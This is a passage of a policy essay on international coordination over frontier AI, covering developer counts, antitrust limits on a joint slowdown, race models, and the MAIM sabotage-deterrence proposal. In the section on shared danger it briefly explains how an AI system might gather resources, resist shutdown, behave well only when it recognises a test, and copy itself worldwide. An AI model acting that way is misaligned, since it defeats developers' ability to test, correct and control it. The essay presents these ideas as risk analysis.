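Training a frontier AI model is expensive, but at hundreds of millions of dollars it costs much less than the first atomic bombs did. Dasdan notes that cheap copying also keeps increasing the number of actors who matter.

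### How many frontier developers there are

There is no agreed list of frontier AI developers, but two documents from September 2026 give a starting point. One is a lawsuit against four American companies, which it calls the chief rivals in AI. The other is a notice in which American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation.

| Who counts as a frontier developer, autumn 2026 | United States | China | Total |
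|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the lawsuit: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Also the six in the notice: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Also Amazon and Meta, which train large models of their own | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Neither document was meant as a ranking, so the wider counts are rough. The Chinese list leaves out ByteDance and Tencent, for example, and a looser definition would add France's Mistral. Grouping the companies by country is also a simplification, because Google runs its main AI laboratory, DeepMind, from London.

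A cut-off based on time changes the answer again. On the index cited earlier, the best open-weight models from Moonshot and Amazon are "near the frontier" if the cut-off is six months behind the leading closed models, but not if it is two months. If the concern is people who can adapt a downloaded model to a dangerous use, there are far too many to list.

Dasdan counts laboratories, universities, states and open-source communities together and finds a large and growing number of actors. He acknowledges that grouping them is a choice, and that a single model of costs and benefits may not fit them all. The grouping is probably wrong for a cap on the largest training runs, since most of these actors could not carry out a run large enough to break the cap. It makes more sense for a rule about the use or release of models.

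The nuclear count also depends on the definition, because nine states have nuclear weapons but more could build them. On the narrower definitions, fewer countries have frontier AI than have nuclear weapons, but more organisations can decide to build it.

### What each extra actor adds to the risk

A larger group can weaken each member's reasons for holding back. Dasdan, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a case in which cheating gives the cheater a fixed gain and does a fixed total harm that all parties share equally. Suppose the gain is 1 and the harm is 10. A cheater among three parties bears 3.3 of the harm and ends up worse off, while one among thirty bears only 0.33 and ends up better off. Cheating benefits the cheater once there are more than ten parties.

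This argument holds only if the harm is divided among the parties. A disaster that struck every party in full would harm the cheater just as much no matter how many other parties there were.

More actors also mean more chances for something to go wrong, even if nobody's incentives change. If each of n actors breaks an agreement with probability p in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach that year is

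1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each actor independently has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 6 percent with three actors and 45 percent with thirty. With three actors, the chance reaches 45 percent over ten years.

The independence assumption is weak because actors watch and imitate one another. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan began its own tests on 28 May. Such imitation doesn't make the first breach more likely, but it can quickly turn one breach into several.

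Suppose that a single event, such as a discovery that made cheating much easier, would lead all thirty actors to break the agreement, and that this event has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The yearly chance of at least one breach is then 2 percent, compared with 45 percent if each actor independently had a 2 percent chance of breaking the agreement. The average number of breaches is 0.6 a year in both cases, but with a shared cause they all happen at once, and the agreement is unlikely to survive that. Isolated breaches may be tolerable, as when the NPT survived North Korea's departure.

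The formula also treats all actors alike. A breach by a leading developer would probably matter more than one by a company a year behind, and a government might watch the leaders more closely.

### Governments and their AI companies

A treaty could have fewer parties than there are developers, because the developers are companies. All twelve in the table have their headquarters in the United States or China, and each government can regulate the firms in its own country. This is a stronger position than Washington had with South Korea, because a government can demand a company's records, send in inspectors and prosecute its managers, but can't do any of these to an ally.

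China can use this power quickly. In November 2020, its regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. American agencies can also pressure companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic one day after technology leaders signed the White House accord on AI, as Ruberry reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

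Dasdan objects that strict rules in one country may drive AI development to another, since software is easier to move than a factory. This objection applies more to small developers than to those at the frontier, which would need access to tens of thousands of chips in the new country.

Company ownership also makes a violation harder to interpret. If inspectors found a forbidden training run at a private laboratory, the rival state would have to decide whether the company had disobeyed its government or the government had knowingly let it happen. The Khan network raised the same question. Pakistan maintained that Khan had sold centrifuge technology without its approval, but many outsiders never believed it.

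Legal power is of little use to a government that acts too late. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's head, Amodei, worried that early policy measures were at least a year behind AI's progress. He wrote that policy "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Congress has moved slowly since then. In July, members of both parties introduced a House bill to require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

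Congress can act quickly. Within a year of Hiroshima, it passed the law that made fissile material government property, but by then the government already owned the plants and employed or paid most of the experts.

Most AI expertise is inside companies. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) warned that outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is keeping its promises. They recommended independent audits and public funding for the computing power academics need to check companies' claims. They also observed that developers, who want to know that their competitors aren't cutting corners, have the same difficulty checking on one another.

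Companies can also lobby the government that is supposed to restrain them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release, though developers can decline to take part. Newsday (2026) reports that he had postponed a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that it could weaken America's technological lead. The new version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called a victory for the industry.

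The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Dasdan cites, argues that the governments with the most leverage over AI companies are generally the least interested in using it, while those most interested have little leverage. If he is right, the small number of countries involved is less of an advantage than it looks, because these countries gain the most from the industry.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

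Companies could try to restrain themselves without waiting for governments. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause gathered thousands of signatures, but no pause followed. In September 2026, the leading companies took up the idea but faced an obstacle in competition law, which has no real counterpart among nuclear-armed governments.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying US subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would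 have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money.

The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object to a private deal among rivals, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

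The complaint rests largely on public statements, and agreeing in public that a slowdown would be good is different from agreeing to carry one out. But an actual deal would carry serious legal risk. American courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to restrict output, whatever the motive. They judge many other joint projects by a "rule of reason", weighing the effects on competition.

Safety has failed as an antitrust defence before. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that a restraint on competition cannot be justified by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

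The companies disagree about whether they need a legal exemption to work together on safety. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that work on safety need not wait for an exemption or a new law. Miller, a competition lawyer, partly supports Altman in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates sharing safety research, which is probably legal, from agreeing on how fast to release new models, which may well be illegal.

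Officials have mostly been hostile to a waiver. Senators had tried earlier in the year to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Giving his personal opinion, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking protection from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump had the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. From the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request a ruse.

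Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down would also spare them some of the cost of competing. Dasdan similarly argues that mergers that would help firms coordinate on shorter working hours would also help them fix prices.

Official guidance may be a middle course between an antitrust exemption and no protection. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. One preferred direct regulation, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. The respondents were anonymous and chosen by a business lobby, so they may not represent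 the profession.

Competition law is a much smaller obstacle to a treaty than to a private pact. If governments agreed on a cap and legislated it, companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another. An American waiver for a private pact would not bind European competition authorities. Moonshot or DeepSeek could also keep training while the American companies held back.

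## Belief in a decisive advantage

The most a state could gain by breaking or refusing an AI agreement is a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons once seemed to offer one too. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controls in 1946, when only the Americans had the bomb. They first limited their arsenals in 1972, when each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

### From monopoly to parity

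The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for ending it to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

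Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and negotiate controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country and stop their own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to build more even after disarming. The Soviets would not lock in that inferiority. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check what Moscow was doing, which they refused to do. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan was never put into effect.

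A different order of steps might not have saved it. Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. The United States had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946, and its monopoly neither stopped the Soviet programme nor forced Moscow to accept American terms.

During the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. An attacker could no longer destroy them all, and the surviving missiles could ruin its cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. Once a country had it, more warheads added little. The Pentagon estimated in the late 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 percent of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy 77 percent.

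The Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles by 1970. In 1972, the two countries froze the number of missile launchers each had and limited missile defences to two sites each. The limit on defences kept both countries vulnerable, so neither could plan to strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in return.

Satellites had also made missiles easier to count, so parity was not the only change. Some agreements don't need parity. The Americans were far ahead when they signed the partial test ban in 1963, and in 1922 Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. The competition also continued after parity, as both superpowers put more warheads on each missile. But neither superpower signed a limit on its nuclear arsenal while one of them could still hope to win.

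Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint, because a race that might end in a lasting monopoly gives the leader no reason to accept even mutual monitoring. Warning a rival would only weaken the leader's advantage.

### How a small lead in AI could grow

The case for a decisive advantage starts with the possibility that AI systems could do most AI research. A better model would then help its owner build the next one sooner, and the next one would speed up the work again. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the same feedback could improve AI chips and the factories that make them. Researchers call the extreme version of this feedback an intelligence explosion.

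As AI sped up research, two developers on the same path would stay the same number of months apart, but they would make more progress each month. Suppose the follower is three months behind, roughly the lag of the best open-weight model in December 2026. If AI made research ten times faster, the leader would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and if a hundred times faster, by 25 years. The follower would still reach the same point three months later, unless the leader used that time to stop it.

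Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers on what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that rivals have less to fear from any particular weapon than from the leader's ability to invent and field new ones faster than anyone else. They quote Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

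Faster research alone would not be enough for a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* adds two conditions. The military gain has to arrive very quickly, because rivals could see a gradual gain coming and keep up or interfere. It also has to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country has not lost if it can still destroy its rival's cities.

The nuclear condition is demanding because one American missile submarine carries about 90 warheads, so an attack that missed a single submarine would fail. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how advanced AI might find submarines by detecting their wakes or faint disturbances in water temperature. But the article also predicts that AI will help submarines hide, for example by steering swarms of underwater drones that imitate them. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence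 Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

### Why a lead might not last

Those trailing in AI have so far caught up within months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to end the American nuclear monopoly. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the forecasters Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get decisively ahead, because the two are probably only months apart.

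Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research would break this pattern. They may be right, and the record of rivals catching up can't settle the question, because people still directed the research in that period. Rivals also couldn't distil the leader's best model if the leader kept it to itself. They could still spy on the project, however. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a project open to espionage will probably lose its lead, but that sealing it off may frighten rivals into attacking.

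Armies and economies also take a long time to absorb a new technology. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than inventing them. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that armed forces gain from a technology only after they have worked it into their training, doctrine and routines.

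If adoption is the bottleneck, being first to train a model matters less. A Lawfare article argues that "race" is the wrong metaphor because competition in AI has no finish line. A RAND study suggests that countries that don't reach advanced AI first could still pull ahead later if they handle the accidents and disruption it causes better than their rivals.

Slow adoption is a strong argument against an overnight change in the balance of power. The argument is weaker for software that needs little adoption, such as software used for a cyberattack on a rival's command systems. On present evidence, a lead of months does not look decisive, but nobody has observed a lead in fully automated AI research.

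### When governments act on the belief

A false belief in a decisive advantage could prevent an agreement as effectively as a true one. Some American leaders already talk as if the winner will take everything. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

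Such claims may help create the race they describe, because Chinese officials can read them too. If those officials come to believe that an American victory would be permanent, they will have a reason to speed up, steal or attack.

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but may also lead them to neglect its dangers. Uncertainty could be more useful than belief or disbelief. Daley thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

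Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead, because estimates of an AI system's abilities are often wrong, whereas missiles can be counted. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior officials in Washington still needed further evidence before they accepted that the American monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable signal when somebody first runs a superintelligent AI.

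### Three models of an AI race

Game theorists have tried to work out when belief in a large prize leads to a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assume that several teams are competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

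The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A quantity called enmity, e, is 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the teams know one another's abilities, a leader whose ability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ can afford a safety level of

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and winning. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent. More teams generally raise the chance of disaster because they narrow the leader's expected lead.

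Teams in this model take fewer risks when they don't know how able their rivals are, or even how able they are themselves. This counts against the hope that transparency alone will calm a race. But the teams in the model cannot agree to stop, and the main purpose of transparency in arms control is to make such agreements possible.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the decision whether to race. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the harm from war,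 misuse or an AI that escapes control.

Accelerating alone pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value of the improved chance of winning. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2, and one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Who accelerates | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 6 | 6 |
| This country only | 7 | 5 |
| The other country only | 3 | 1 |
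| Both countries | 5 | 3 |

When the cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. When the cost is 3, the game becomes a coordination game, and a country that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to accelerate.

Belief in a decisive advantage raises A − B. If the countries valued first place at 50 instead of 10, they would be tempted to accelerate at any cost below 12. Their estimates of the prize and the danger therefore determine which game they are playing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same estimates, but real rivals may not.

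Even in the coordination game, a race remains possible. The shared risk is assumed to be the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second adds no danger by joining in. This is a strong assumption. If a second hasty programme added to the risk, a country would have some reason to stay careful even after its rival had begun to race.

In another version of the model, countries earn commercial returns from their investments until AGI arrives. These returns matter most while AGI seems distant. If the cost is 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable only if it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50 percent chance, it has to earn at least 1 more. If the cost is 3, the effect reverses. Caution then remains stable even if accelerating alone earns up to 0.11 more per round at a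 10 percent chance, or up to 1 more at a 50 percent chance. An approaching breakthrough therefore makes an agreement harder to sustain when states see AGI mostly as a prize, but easier when they see it mostly as a danger.

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the racers' own assumptions and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If superintelligence would give its owner power over every other army, building it could provoke an attack, and losing control of it would be a catastrophe even for the winner. It could also let the few people who control it overthrow their country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that cares above all about survival would prefer that nobody build such a system, and would race only if it expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game.

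In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore decides to build. For it to hold back, inspections would have to convince it that the chance of China cheating was below 10 percent.

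The two papers are compatible. Katzke and Futerman assume that states value survival far above domination, which amounts to a high c and a modest A − B. A government that wanted to dominate others, or thought it could manage the danger, would face the prisoner's dilemma again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Dasdan, who is much more pessimistic, acknowledges that he has not shown in general that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. All these results follow from payoffs the researchers chose, so they show what an agreement depends on but not how likely one is.

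### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If states cannot agree to hold back, they might deter each other instead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain dominance through superintelligence, because each would expect a rival to sabotage its project before it succeeded. The rival might begin by covertly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

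MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate, but MAIM relies on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence therefore works even if the victim can't identify the saboteur, as long as a project's owner expects somebody to wreck it. They consider AI projects easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

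Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* sets out the premises on which the threat rests. China would have to believe that American superintelligence meant domination, and prefer risking war to accepting it. The United States would then have to prefer giving up some AI development to fighting China. So the threat is credible only among governments that already believe in a decisive advantage, and that belief also makes them reluctant to sign a treaty.

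Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, points out that the reasoning is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to gain access to a rival's laboratories but need that access to know when the threat applies.

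Analysts also disagree about what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger be thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that companies will hand over the work gradually, a little more each month, so no single step will seem to justify an attack. The last stretch could also be too quick for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They add that vague warnings can still deter. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive.

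Abecassis's most damaging objection is that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI work but never stopped the projects.

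Delay may not be enough to deter a government that expects either to dominate its rivals or be dominated by them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that has to protect its project against attack must divert money and effort from research, and it would warn others of its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

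But protecting AI projects from hacking and covert sabotage could also make the stand-off more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that missile strikes would then be the only threat left. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless, though they think one might take the risk if its rival were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan, where the two powers could already end up fighting.

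Hendrycks and Khoja think much of this danger comes from the race itself and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened state might resort to sabotage anyway. Their proposals for agreed warnings, inspections and talks about red lines could make sabotage less chaotic, but they would also make MAIM much more like a restraint agreement, with most of the same verification problems.

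### What the strikes on Iran suggest

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The attacks did heavy damage. But Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. After the strikes, inspectors lost access to this stockpile, the most important material in the programme, so outsiders knew less about it than before.

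Perry World House judged in November 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to make Iran negotiate its programme away, had not yet succeeded. Nobody can know how far Iran would have got without the attacks, and a delay may be worth a lot to those who fear an Iranian bomb. But force has not yet replaced an agreement. Iraq's example also suggests caution, since it pursued the bomb through a larger secret programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

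In several ways, Iran was an easier target than a leading AI power would be. It had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and its attackers had spent years studying a few sites. American and Chinese AI companies use many data centres, and they can copy a model's weights to a safe place far more easily than Iran could move its uranium. But most data centres stand in the open, whereas Iran had built Fordow inside a mountain. A developer that lost its data centres would keep its model but might need years to replace the chips.

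The strikes could also make governments warier of inspection. Some of the bombed sites were under IAEA safeguards, so their locations were known. A government asked to declare its data centres might reasonably fear that it was supplying a list of targets, and Coe and Vaynman identify this fear as a barrier to arms control. It would grow if states used sabotage to enforce an AI agreement.

### Making second place survivable

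Other researchers at RAND want to lower the stakes by making a rival's breakthrough easier to survive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They would strengthen the network of companies, equipment and infrastructure behind American AI so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers a combination of resilience, mutual restraint and assurances to threats of preventive war.

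This conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters warn states against hardening AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Nuclear history supports both sides. Deterrence worked because cities were exposed while submarines were safe. In AI, the same data centres would run the economy and produce the decisive advantage, so a state cannot easily protect one and leave the other open to attack.

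Resilience would have to cover more than data centres to change the incentive to race. A country that could keep its nuclear forces, power grid and government working despite a rival's more advanced AI would lose less by coming second. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, that raises B, and a smaller gap between A and B makes it more likely that staying cautious is worthwhile. A state can begin this work without its rival's consent, which a treaty would require.

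## Shared danger and the time left to act on it

A country that has prepared for a rival's breakthrough can still be harmed by its own AI. A system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it as much as any other. Of all the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, this one gives the most reason for optimism about an agreement, because it can make restraint worthwhile even for a country that considers only its own interests.

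### When holding back pays even if the rival races

A nuclear warhead mainly threatens other countries, though its owner runs some risk too. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons engineer who later reviewed the accident credited a single low-voltage switch with preventing a catastrophe. Smoke from a large nuclear war could also ruin harvests in the attacker's own country. But a state can protect its warheads against accidents without giving any up, and the smoke would come only after a war.

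Humans could lose control of an AI system without a war or an equipment failure. People who worry about this argue that developers do not write a model's goals directly. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so the model may end up with goals that only resemble the intended ones. They also argue that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a capable enough system would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. It could hide this by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. Once it had copied itself to computers around the world, the country that built it would be no safer than its rivals.

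Under some conditions, a state that believes this should hold back even if its rival doesn't. Suppose each country's project has a chance r of causing a disaster that costs both countries D, and coming second costs a country S. If both race, the two risks are independent and each country has an even chance of coming second. A country whose rival is already racing can join in, which at least halves its chance of coming second but raises the chance of disaster from r to 1 − (1 − r)². Staying out is better if

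S / D < 2r / (1 + r).

| Chance of disaster from each project | Staying out pays if coming second is less bad than this share of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |

A leader who thinks that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe will therefore join the race at any level of risk. The result also depends on the second project adding its own danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it adds none, so a country gains nothing by staying out alone. A second project probably does add some danger, but less than if its risks were independent of the first's, since two projects that use similar methods might fail in similar ways.

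An agreement is still worth more than one-sided restraint, because a country that holds back alone remains exposed to its rival's project. But leaders act on the value of r they believe, whatever the real danger. If only one government believes in the danger, its rival may see its warnings as a trick to slow others down.

### How much danger experts see

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less certain, but thinks human extinction is likely if AI takes over its own improvement as soon as current trends suggest.

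The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, whose effects arrived over decades as people learned to use it. They argue that people can control a powerful system without perfecting its goals, by limiting its access, monitoring and auditing it, and building in fail-safes, as engineers do with other unreliable machines. They also doubt that companies would hand important decisions to a system before it had proved reliable on smaller ones.

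Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI the way states restrict nuclear material. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few hands, so that one failure could do more damage. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse. If they are right, r is small and shared danger gives rivals little reason to accept a cap.

The argument is strongest for hospitals and banks, which adopt new software cautiously. It is weaker for AI companies, which face competition and can give a new model broad access to their own research the day it is ready.

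AI researchers fall between these positions. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more. The survey dates from late 2023, and people who know how to build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects.

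People with a record of accurate forecasting were less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while these "superforecasters" gave 0.38 percent. The superforecasters have since turned out to underestimate AI's progress. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This error is stronger evidence that they underestimated the pace of AI progress than that they underestimated the risk of extinction.

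Experts may disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

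If a government put the risk of disaster from each project at 5 percent, the survey's median, it would stay out of the race on its own only if it thought coming second was less than a tenth as bad as the disaster. Few leaders talk about losing the AI race as if it would do so little harm by comparison. At the risk levels most experts estimate, shared danger is therefore a better argument for a joint limit than for one country stopping alone.

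### How the nuclear danger became visible

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed every government how powerful and dangerous nuclear weapons were. It had killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of the year. The talks on the Baruch Plan still failed in 1946.

Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests harmed the countries that carried them out. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Researchers in St Louis later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's milk teeth. A campaign against testing grew in the United States and abroad.

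In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June, and in August they signed the partial test ban.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout from nuclear testing, but the superpowers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. They had given up only the kind of testing that harmed their own people. Governments might likewise limit AI systems that could escape their control while continuing to build the ones they trust to attack only their enemies.

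The world also survived the events that showed how dangerous nuclear weapons are. An AI disaster large enough to convince every government of the danger might leave nobody able to respond, while smaller accidents are easy to explain away.

### What AI systems did in 2026

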